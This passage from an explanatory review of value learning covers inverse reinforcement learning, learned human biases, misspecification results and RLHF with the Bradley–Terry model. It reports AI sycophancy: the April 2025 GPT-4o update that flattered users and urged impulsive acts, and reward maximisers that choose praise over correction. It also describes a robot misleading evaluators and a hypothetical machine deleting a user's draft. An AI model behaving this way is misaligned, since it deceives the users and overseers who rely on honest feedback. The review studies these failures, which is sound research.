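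His explanation is that people value many things because of what those things lead to. The Bayesian models of goal inference described earlier explain an action by the value it serves, and he extends them so that one value can explain another. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. The impact is the expected value of x if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't, with probabilities taken from the person's own beliefs.

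He applies this to a woman called Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. To use invented numbers, suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her and not having it 0, and she thinks the vaccine will cut her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected loss from flu is 3 without the vaccine and 1 with it, so the impact is 2. If the sore arm is worth −0.5, being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and she would have no reason to accept the sore arm.

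The same formula works in reverse. An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated, and knows about the sore arm and her beliefs, can infer that avoiding the flu is worth at least 2.5 to her, since a fifth of that covers the cost. The observer can then predict that she would welcome a new nasal spray with the same effect, even though nobody has offered her one. An observer using standard IRL might instead conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. That observer could not then predict her view of the spray, and might recommend vaccination even if she were immune.

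This inference depends on knowing her beliefs. If she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by only two percentage points, the same choice implies that avoiding the flu is worth at least 25 to her. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a person's beliefs are false. His example is someone who smokes only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. The formula gives the value he attaches to smoking, but someone still has to decide whether an AI should act on that value or on the one he would attach if he were better informed.

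The scorpion is also an easy case, because it threatens things that nearly everyone values and has no benefit to weigh against them. Suppose a new drug permanently removed grief. It would prevent a lot of suffering, but people might feel less attached to those they had lost. We can use the formula to add up these effects, but the answer depends on how much a person cares about each one, and they may never have had to choose between them. The paper gives a formula and examples, but no experiment to measure how often such inferences succeed.

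### Weighing one person's interests against another's

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a learner might infer such weights in one area, the trade-offs people make between their own interests and those of others. A child sees only a few of these decisions but eventually forms views about people they have never met. The model explains this by having the child infer how much others care about a few general principles rather than about each individual.

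The model has six principles: concern for oneself, for relatives, for one's own group, for everyone, for people with whom one has a relationship of mutual help, and for members of a wider cooperative community. Each agent gives each principle a weight, and the weights add up to one. In its basic form, the value of an outcome to an agent is

U = w × (own welfare) + (1 − w) × Σ α × (other person's welfare)

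where w is the weight on oneself and α is the sum of the weights of every principle that covers the other person. A separate term can add to α for personal feelings such as love or hatred.

Suppose Anna gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.3 to relatives, 0.2 to her own group and 0.1 to everyone. She can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 30.

| Who would gain | α | Value to Anna of helping | Likely choice |
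|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | 0.6 | +6.8 | Helps |
| A stranger from her group | 0.3 | +1.4 | Helps |
| A stranger from another group | 0.1 | −2.2 | Refuses |

An observer who has inferred these weights from Anna's other decisions can predict what she would do for a cousin she has just discovered. The learner in the model infers the weights with Bayes' rule, assuming that agents choose noisily but mostly well. It also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so each decision it sees provides some information about the whole group.

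Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its relatives and its own group. It soon inferred the weights of its relatives and fellow members, but remained quite uncertain about the other group. The simulations show that a few principles can make a hard learning problem manageable when the learner has the correct principles and the correct planner. Real people may use principles that the model leaves out, such as rules against certain acts whatever the consequences.

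The paper suggests that machines could learn human values in this way, and that designers would have to choose how much structure to build in. A machine with too little structure learns slowly and generalises badly, while one with too much can't represent what people care about.

The simulated agents' weights also changed over time. Each generation partly adopted the values of the people it cared about, and adjusted its principles to fit its feelings for particular individuals. Someone who cared mostly about her own group and then became attached to an outsider might start giving more weight to everyone. When a quarter of the agents formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, the society became mostly impartial within three generations. When they formed attachments mainly to people they already met often, impartial values took about ten generations to become more common than narrow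 ones. A machine that learned the first generation's values and never updated them would keep values that later generations had abandoned.

### What people can't tell a machine

People often misread each other. A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* notes that judgments such as "he just wants money" can be badly mistaken, not just simplified. Armstrong agrees that we aren't as good at this as we think, but says we agree on far more than we notice. For example, nobody doubts that a man who is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches is angry.

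The errors are also systematic. In his exchange with Byrnes, Armstrong says that people tend to see groups they don't belong to as united and often deliberately evil. Byrnes thinks that people who dehumanise others can still read their motives fairly well, as a prison guard can see that a prisoner is trying to escape. Both could be right, since seeing that someone wants to escape is much easier than understanding why. The simulated learner was unsure about outsiders because it had seen few of their decisions, and more data could correct that. Prejudice is harder to correct, because a machine that learns from people's judgments of each other will have the prejudice in its labels.

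People are often unsure of their own values, so we can't always check a reading of someone's values by asking them. Someone may spend years training as a lawyer and then decide that the ambition was really her parents'. She talks as if she has discovered something about herself. On one account she has, and her feelings along the way were evidence, though she may give some less weight than others, as the doughnut buyer might put his pleasure at the counter down to a bad day. A machine that had helped her become a lawyer would then have been helping her make a mistake. But perhaps her wants simply changed, in which case the machine would have given her what she wanted at the time.

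On some questions, most people have no settled view for a machine to learn. One is how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, which is the subject of population ethics. Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and another has a trillion people with a welfare of 1. Total welfare is higher in the second future, at 1,000 billion against 800 billion, but average welfare is far higher in the first. Everyday decisions rarely help to choose between these standards. When a hospital decides how to treat a thousand patients, total and average welfare usually rank its options the same way, because the number of patients is fixed. So a machine could learn everything about how people make such decisions and still not know which future they would choose. De Font-Reaulx's method doesn't help much either, because the disagreement is about what to value.

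A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that a machine should treat what it learns as "interim" values, which people hold while they are still working out what they really want. The commenter also asks whether a machine could learn to solve philosophical problems by watching people try, and then surpass them. In 2018, Shah thought this was hard and researchers had not yet tackled it. A more modest goal would be a machine that leaves people to think for themselves and protects them from manipulation by other machines. But such a machine would have to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, and the commenter doubts that this is much easier than learning to reason about philosophy.

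## From 2019: learning people's mistakes from data

If researchers can't write down how people go wrong, a machine might learn it from a large record of what people do. Two years before the first serious attempt, Steinhardt and Evans warned that such a machine could predict people very well and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull exercises to pass an exam on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys dull exercises predicts her correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the exam but misjudges two of her evenings off is right on only 98. A machine that picked the more accurate model would offer her more exercises and wouldn't remind her about the exam.

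One might reply that finer details would reveal whether she is studying for an exam, since someone who is would skip exercises that aren't on the syllabus. Steinhardt and Evans call a similar objection reasonable, but say this kind of expectation failed in language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet as of 2017 the models that best predicted the next word mostly treated a sentence as a plain string.

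### A network in place of the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested whether a machine could learn the planner. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. She misjudged how long the work would take. A machine that instead attributed her lateness to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so she could write it again.

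Shah and colleagues thought there was no hope of knowing exactly which bias a person is displaying, so they replaced the hand-written planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The machine can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrator's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Adjusting both freely runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar tasks. This still allows for a demonstrator who seeks the lowest reward, so they tried two ways of excluding that:

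1. The researchers tell the machine what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the machine uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
2. The network first learns to copy simulated perfect planners. The machine then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator, which tends to keep the planner close to rational.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One agent planned perfectly, and one saw only nearby rewards. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naive and one sophisticated. An overconfident agent underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Six more agents used the same planners with random noise added. For comparison, the researchers trained networks to copy either a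 perfect planner or a noisy one, and kept those networks fixed while inferring rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Fixed: perfect planner | Fixed: noisy planner | Learned: some rewards known | Learned: starts near rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
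| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

On average, learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the better of the two fixed assumptions. But a network only approximates planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning, the score for a perfect demonstrator rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

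The paper's detailed results are more mixed. The exact calculation beat both learned planners on all six demonstrators without noise, even those whose biases it ignored. But it earned only 8.7% on a perfect planner with noise, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, well below both learned planners. Since real people are noisy, the case for learning the planner is somewhat better than the paper's conclusion suggests.

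The researchers also tried adjusting the network and rewards together without starting near rational. Acting on the inferred rewards then earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version better predicted what the demonstrator would do on new grids with the walls moved. For a perfect demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, against 63.6% for the version that started near rational. Choosing by prediction accuracy alone would therefore have favored the version whose inferred rewards were nearly useless, much as in the exam example.

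All of these demonstrators were simulated, and each method had 8,000 demonstrations to learn from. With real people, someone would have to supply the known rewards. That is possible in some areas. For example, we know that chess players usually want to win, so a machine could learn how they go wrong. But Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks, so a person's mistakes at chess may reveal little about why they buy doughnuts.

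### How wrong the model can be

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error a machine can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses g for the function that turns a person's true rewards R* into behaviour, and f for the machine's assumption about g. With unlimited data, the machine settles on rewards R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). It can tolerate the difference between f and g if R′ always has the same optimal policies as R*.

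Their theorem for the noisy-choice model covers people who take every available action at least occasionally. The model tolerates a person's errors if and only if, in every situation s,

argmaxₐ π(a|s) = argmaxₐ Q*(s,a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q*(s,a) is the true value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The person's most frequent action must always be the best one. If it is, the pattern of their errors doesn't matter. So the standard model can cope with a man who occasionally lapses and buys a harmful doughnut on three evenings out of ten, but not with the man who habitually buys one on seven.

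The machine may need to know more than the best policy, because that policy may be unavailable and it would then have to choose among the others. If the inferred rewards must rank every policy correctly, the only error the noisy-choice model can tolerate is a wrong value of β. The older assumption that people plan perfectly tolerates no error, even if the machine only has to find the best policy.

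Inference with any of the standard models also goes wrong if the assumed discount rate is wrong. Suppose a man halves the value of anything he has to wait a day for. A snack tonight is worth 1 to him and a supper tomorrow is worth 2.2, so the supper feels like 1.1 and he usually waits for it. A machine that is given the snack's value and β, but assumes he multiplies by 0.9 for each day's delay, will infer that the supper is worth 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. If the machine later uses that figure with his real discount rate, it will value the supper at 0.61 and wrongly give him the snack.

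Skalse and Abate found this result surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. Their test is strict, though, since any change in the optimal policies counts as a failure. They expect that a nearly correct discount rate would usually give nearly correct results, but they didn't analyse that case.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the size of the error instead. They described the rewards by a list of numbers θ and asked how far the machine's estimate θ̃ was from the true θ*. Their first result is discouraging, and applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset and any model, there could be a person who differs from the model as little as we like, but whose data lead the machine to a badly wrong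 θ̃. This person would have to behave oddly at exactly the recorded actions. For example, if the data included a turn of 12.73 degrees, the driver might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by exactly that amount. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

Their second result is more encouraging. If the person's policy π* and the model π̃ both change smoothly enough as the rewards change, then

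E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π*‖π̃)]

The left side is the average squared error in the rewards. D is the KL divergence introduced earlier, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c measures how sharply an action's log-probability curves as the rewards change. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.2. Cutting the divergence to a quarter would lower that second limit to 0.1.

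The smoothness condition is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, increasing chocolate's reward further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though it sounds natural.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated biases and on 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually mixed in a policy learned from the players' own flights. As the model came closer to how the players flew, the error in the inferred pad location fell.

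This is good evidence that better models of people help, but it doesn't show how to get them from behaviour alone. The divergence in the theorem compares the person with the model when both have the true rewards θ*, so nobody can measure it without already knowing what the person wants. In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew where the pad was. A model that treats the doughnut buyer as perfectly anti-rational also predicts his behaviour perfectly if we reverse his wants. Given his true wants, it predicts the opposite of what he does, so its divergence is large and the theorem doesn't rule out a large error in the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model of the person would lead to only one θ, so they set aside the ambiguity that remains even when the planner is known.

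### Hard choices reveal more than easy ones

People's choices can reveal more about their preferences when the people choosing are unsure of the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be how bad it is, in the doctor's view, to treat someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c how bad it is not to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. The doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c.

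If the tests were always conclusive, q would be 0 or 1 for every patient. Every competent doctor would make the same decisions, and an observer could never learn c. But suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a heart attack. A doctor with a c of 0.1 will treat this patient and a doctor with a c of 0.4 won't. By watching where a doctor's decisions switch, the observer can find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after

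m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients near the switching point are. If p is 1, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If such patients are ten times rarer, it takes about 740.

The method can still work when the doctor ignores some information. For example, a busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and make the best decision based on those. If the observer knows which measurements the doctor uses, the same formula applies, with q calculated from those measurements alone. If not, the observer may still be able to learn c under further technical conditions, but will need to see many more decisions. The observer can also use the method to compare how a doctor weighs the two errors for insured and uninsured patients, which would help reveal discrimination.

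Laidlaw and Russell avoid the impossibility result by assuming that a correct decision is always better for the doctor than an incorrect one, which excludes a doctor who wants patients to die. They also assume that the doctor makes the best use of whatever evidence he considers, and that the observer knows the true probabilities. These assumptions allow for a doctor who overlooks an ECG, but not for a doctor who knows what he should do and is too tired to do it.

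Irrational choices can reveal more about what a person wants than rational ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example with two rewards close to a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't learn which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, or they might conclude that the person doesn't mind falling into the hole.

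### When people misunderstand what is happening

The players who crashed in Lunar Lander wanted to reach the pad but were wrong about how the spacecraft moved. Reddy, Dragan and Levine had already tried to infer such mistaken beliefs in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). Their algorithm uses a set of training tasks to learn how a person thinks the world works, then uses that model to infer rewards in new tasks. In one case, the game ran more slowly in the learned model than in reality. The simulated users acted almost optimally given their mistaken beliefs, and assuming this lets the algorithm attribute a crash to a false belief instead of a wish to crash.

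Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether such beliefs affect the feedback people give to machines. In a randomised trial, 211 participants learned how movement worked in a grid world, then received written instructions that changed their understanding of it. They gave feedback by choosing between two routes, correcting a route, or switching the agent off. In all three cases, the instructions affected people's feedback partly by changing how they thought the grid world worked.

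For example, someone who wrongly believes that the floor near a pit is slippery might approve of a long detour, and a machine could conclude that they like long walks. Because Shaheen and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, the groups should have wanted the same things on average. If the instructions changed only what people believed, any difference in feedback must come from those beliefs. Outside an experiment, a machine can't usually rely on this, because people with different beliefs often want different things too. The trial is good evidence that the problem exists, but a grid world can't show how large it is elsewhere.

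Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to correct for evaluators' mistaken beliefs. They start from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes gave the robot good ratings because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. If a machine had a model of the evaluators' beliefs, it could interpret those ratings as approval of grasping the ball rather than of placing the hand in front of it.

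In their model, people judge behaviour by a set of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The rating of a video o is

rating(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) × R(ω)

where ε(o, ω) is how strongly the evaluator believes that feature ω is present, R(ω) is how much they value it, and the sum runs over the features. To use invented numbers, suppose an evaluator believes that the robot grasped the ball in one video and rates it 5. In another video, they believe that it grasped the ball but also knocked over a glass, and they rate it 3. Grasping must be worth 5 to them and knocking over a glass −2. If the hand never touched the ball in the first video, and nothing else happened, the machine can work out that its true value was 0.

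If the evaluator had seen only the second video, the machine could calculate that the two values add up to 3, but not what either value is. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different videos are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

For this to work, the machine must already have been given ε, which describes what the evaluator believes about each video. Lang and Forré assume that it has a complete model of how people produce their ratings, except for the values themselves. They accept that nobody could specify people's beliefs so exactly, and show that a more flexible model can also work if it can represent the true beliefs and values. They suggest building one from large pretrained AI models, but haven't tested this. Someone who rates the robot highly out of pity would still mislead the machine.

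### People who are still finding out what they like

People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering they enjoy thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats every early choice as a considered preference will get their tastes wrong.

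One model requires only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time. For example, if the person's total loss after T evenings is at most √T, then after 400 evenings it is at most 20, or 0.05 per evening. A simple observer can do nearly as well by always guessing that the person's latest choice is the best one, which adds at most 1 to the total. This observer only copies the person one evening late, and it succeeds because the person eventually chooses well.

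Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can't reliably learn much more from such a person than which option is best. Once someone watches only thrillers, their choices don't show whether they find comedies almost as good or can't stand them. A machine would need this information when no thriller is available.

The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing noisily. In their second model, the person's estimates of how much they like each option converge on the true values, while their choices follow the noisy-choice rule with a known β. The observer can then infer how much more the person likes thrillers than comedies from how often they choose one over the other. The researchers prove that these frequencies are enough to recover the rewards, up to a constant fixed in advance.

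Both models infer values from behaviour by assuming that people's mistakes fade with experience. This is reasonable for someone choosing films, who finds out within two hours whether they liked one. But if someone has bought a doughnut on most evenings for ten years, a machine making this assumption would conclude that the doughnuts were what he wanted, because he has had plenty of time to learn.

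### Arranging failures to expose a bias

Some biases persist because they affect how people interpret their own experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options. Each choice succeeds or fails, but the observer sees only which option the user chose.

As an illustration, imagine a man choosing between two restaurants. Suppose a good meal seems good to him with probability u, and a bad meal seems good with probability v. If a restaurant serves good meals a fraction μ of the time, he will learn to expect a good meal there with probability

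ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Biechy and colleagues prove that he will behave exactly like an unbiased man whose restaurants really serve good meals a fraction ν of the time, so no amount of watching can distinguish the two. In their simulations, programs trained on thousands of choice histories were correct about half the time, no better than guessing.

How much this matters depends on the bias. Suppose one restaurant is good 80% of the time and the other 40%. If u is 1 and v is 0.5, the restaurants seem good to him 90% and 70% of the time, so he still prefers the better one. If u is 0.2 and v is 0.8, they seem good 32% and 56% of the time, so he comes to prefer the worse one. An observer who sees only his choices would then mistake the worse restaurant for the better one.

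Confirmation bias differs because it depends on what the person already expects. The more certain the man is that a restaurant is good, the more likely he is to explain away a bad meal, so he may keep going to a bad restaurant forever. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices. Biechy and colleagues don't know whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching.

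They show that an observer can detect the bias by intervening. The observer picks an option the user expects to succeed and makes it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could classify an even mix of the two types correctly about 95% of the time after 16 rounds if it also forced the user to keep choosing that option, and after 27 if the user chose freely. The test can fail for the man whose bias doesn't depend on his expectations. If he sometimes mistakes a good meal for a bad one but never the reverse, the observer can't detect his bias by forcing failures.

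Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest low-stakes tests that show consenting people real evidence against their beliefs. Detecting a bias also doesn't show how to correct it, or whether correcting it would benefit the person.

The intervention gives the observer new data, but the conclusion still depends on assuming that the person wants the successes the observer can switch off, and that anyone who keeps choosing a failing option has the specified bias. The researchers acknowledge that real choices may also reflect habits or changing goals. If the doughnut buyer kept going to the bakery after sixteen stale doughnuts, this test would classify him as biased, even if he had always gone there to talk to the baker.

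## From 2019: preferences and approval instead of whole values

Researchers who learn people's mistakes from data still want to infer the values that those mistakes obscure. Another response to the difficulty is to learn only the preferences that matter for a given task. A machine can book a dentist appointment using the information that its user is free on Tuesday and wants to stay on good terms with the dentist, without a model of what the user wants out of life.

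Christiano described this option in 2015, in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious learner infers a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Over months or years, it might pursue very different subgoals from the person's own because it predicts that they will work better. A narrow learner picks up the person's current subgoals, such as fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct the person's errors, but only those the person would recognise. For example, it could remind the doughnut buyer that he has already ordered a cake for tonight, but it would leave his diet to him.

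In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah draws the distinction differently. He calls learning narrow if it produces the behaviour people want in some domain, without any expectation that it will work in novel circumstances. A program that knows what food someone likes is very narrow, and one that helps them achieve their life goals is very general. By this definition, imitation is a form of narrow value learning, even if the machine never represents a goal. A commenter pointed out that Christiano's definition seems to exclude imitation. Shah replied that both definitions refer to the same thing, because imitating a person well enough would require learning their subgoals anyway. He also noted that nearly all work on preference learning, and most work on IRL, was already narrow.

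### How far present subgoals could go

Narrow learning avoids the hardest questions about values, but Christiano himself raises the objection that it might not solve the problem alignment researchers care about most. A sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use them. Such plans would go far beyond correcting errors that anyone can easily recognise. Learning to fix leaking pipes to an owner's satisfaction doesn't teach a machine how a region should share its water over the next century.

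Christiano nevertheless thought that safety researchers had dismissed narrow learning too quickly, and he gave three reasons.

His first reason is that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Most people want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources, and better understand the world and their own wants. A machine could use its full ability to pursue these subgoals and let people decide later how to use the resources. It would need a robust concept of control, but it wouldn't have to settle questions where people's intuitions conflict, such as how many people should exist. It could also keep asking its users questions as circumstances changed.

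The second reason is that a machine that understood people's short-term aims could help them deliberate. When people think a question through, they make errors that defeat those aims, such as forgetting a point they meant to consider. The machine could help remove these errors without knowing what the person ought to conclude. We could then define a good outcome as one that the person would judge good after a long deliberation with such errors removed.

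The third reason is the bootstrapping described earlier. If people with AI assistants can form and carry out very sophisticated plans, the assistants may only need to help with each short-term goal.

The first of these reasons works best for decisions that can wait. If a government has to choose this year between two ways of sharing a river, it can't keep its options open. The concept of control is also less clear than it seems. Suppose a minister accepts every suggestion of an assistant that understands the river far better than she does. She can overrule it at any time but never has a reason to. People would probably disagree about whether she is in control, and a machine that had learned the concept from ordinary cases would have little basis for deciding. Christiano expected effective narrow learning to make controlling even superintelligent systems significantly easier, but said researchers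 didn't yet understand the relationship very well.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The best-known narrow method is *preference learning*, which fits a reward function to people's comparisons between outputs. A rater sees two outputs, A and B, and picks one. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. This is the noisy-choice model from earlier with two options and β set to 1.

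A computer fits the rewards by adjusting them until the formula's probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, r(A) − r(B) must be 1. If 88% prefer B to C, r(B) − r(C) must be 2. The gap between A and C is then 3, so the model predicts that 95% of raters will prefer A to C, which we can test by asking them.

In practice, r is usually a neural network called a reward model, which can also score outputs that nobody has compared. A second system then learns, by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to simple control problems in the early 2010s. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks that control robots. By 2022, other researchers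 were using it to train large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, to follow instructions and to be helpful and harmless. Interest grew rapidly after this success, and RLHF became a standard step in training chat models.

### Recognising what one cannot produce

Imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator's level, but preference learning can go further. Shah points out that supervisors can often judge whether a behaviour is what they wanted even if they couldn't perform it themselves. Similarly, someone who can't sing in tune can often hear which of two singers is flat.

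Leike, Krueger and colleagues made this assumption explicit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assume that for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. A spectator at a game of Go, for example, can see who won without knowing which of two hundred moves decided it. The learning system has to work out which moves deserve the credit. If the person had to demonstrate good moves or score each one, the system would usually not get far beyond that person's understanding of the game.

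Leike and colleagues also give a case where the assumption fails. If the task is to answer a yes-or-no question, checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. That works for a proof, where a reader can check whether each line follows. It is less reliable for an investment tip, since a bad tip can come with a persuasive explanation. They also propose using AI systems trained on easier tasks to help evaluate tasks that people can't evaluate alone. They present all this as a research direction and don't claim that it will succeed.

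Preference learning can also produce a system that is more reliable than any of its raters, if their errors are random. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. With enough ratings, the better answer gets the higher reward, and a system that maximises the reward gives that answer every time.

### When most raters prefer flattery

The same arithmetic works against us when the raters' errors mostly go the same way. Suppose someone asks a chat model to check a business plan that contains a serious mistake. One answer praises the plan and the other points out the mistake. If 60% of raters prefer the praise, the fitted gap is

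r(praise) − r(correction) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The gap is small, but a system that maximises the reward will choose the praise every time. The table compares this system with one that imitates the raters' choices.

| Raters who prefer the praise | Fitted gap | Imitator gives the praise | Maximiser gives the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% of the time | Never |
| 49% | −0.04 | 49% of the time | Never |
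| 51% | 0.04 | 51% of the time | Always |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% of the time | Always |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% of the time | Always |

Real systems usually stop short of the maximum, partly because developers penalise them for straying from an imitative model (covered in a later section). But training still pushes them towards the praise, even though four in ten raters would have chosen the correction.

Different preferences could also produce the same 60%. Every rater might slightly prefer the praise and choose a little erratically, or 60% of raters might always want praise and the other 40% never want it. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases, but in the second we could satisfy everyone by giving the two groups different answers.

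The result can even depend on which other answers the raters see. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that fitting one reward to many people's choices is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores options by their position in each voter's ranking. Suppose we add a third answer that points out the mistake in a rambling way. The 60% rank the praise first, the plain correction second and the rambling one last. The other 40% rank the plain correction first, the rambling one second and the praise last. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the praise wins 60% of its comparisons and the plain correction wins 70%. The fitted reward is now about 0.3 higher for the plain correction than for the praise, although no rater has changed their mind about those two answers.

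Raters may also prefer the praise because they didn't check the plan. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that the Bradley–Terry model typically assumes that people respond only to which option has the higher reward, and leaves out what they pay attention to. They study robots that carry things around people and furniture. Suppose a user compares two routes for a cup of coffee. Route A stays further from a laptop, and she values that at 1. Route B stays further from a person, and she values that at 2. If she considers both, she picks B 73% of the time. If she considers only the laptop, she picks A 73% of the time, and the robot infers that the laptop matters more to her than the person.

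Merker and colleagues' robot works out from earlier demonstrations which features the user has neglected. It then chooses comparisons that differ in those features and asks the user to focus on them. In simulations, choosing comparisons this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the learned rewards significantly, and they worked better together. This works for neglected features that a user can easily see once someone mentions them. Looking longer at the business plan won't help a rater who doesn't understand accounts, but a model of what raters believe, like Lang and Forré's, could in principle correct for her ignorance.

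### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI researchers call a system's tendency to say what its users want to hear *sycophancy*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

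OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that in this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model's responses were too supportive and insincere.

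Suppose a user has had a bad day and asks whether to resign tonight. A warm yes may earn a thumbs-up within seconds, but if she regrets resigning three months later, that regret never reaches the training data. Facebook's news feed had a similar problem with quick clicks.

OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it admits the company's own failure, but it includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the other changes in the update. The episode also shows that training on human feedback doesn't produce a fixed level of sycophancy. The level depends on which signals developers reward and how heavily, and OpenAI could go back to an earlier version of the same model that was noticeably less sycophantic.

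### Rating the action instead of the outcome

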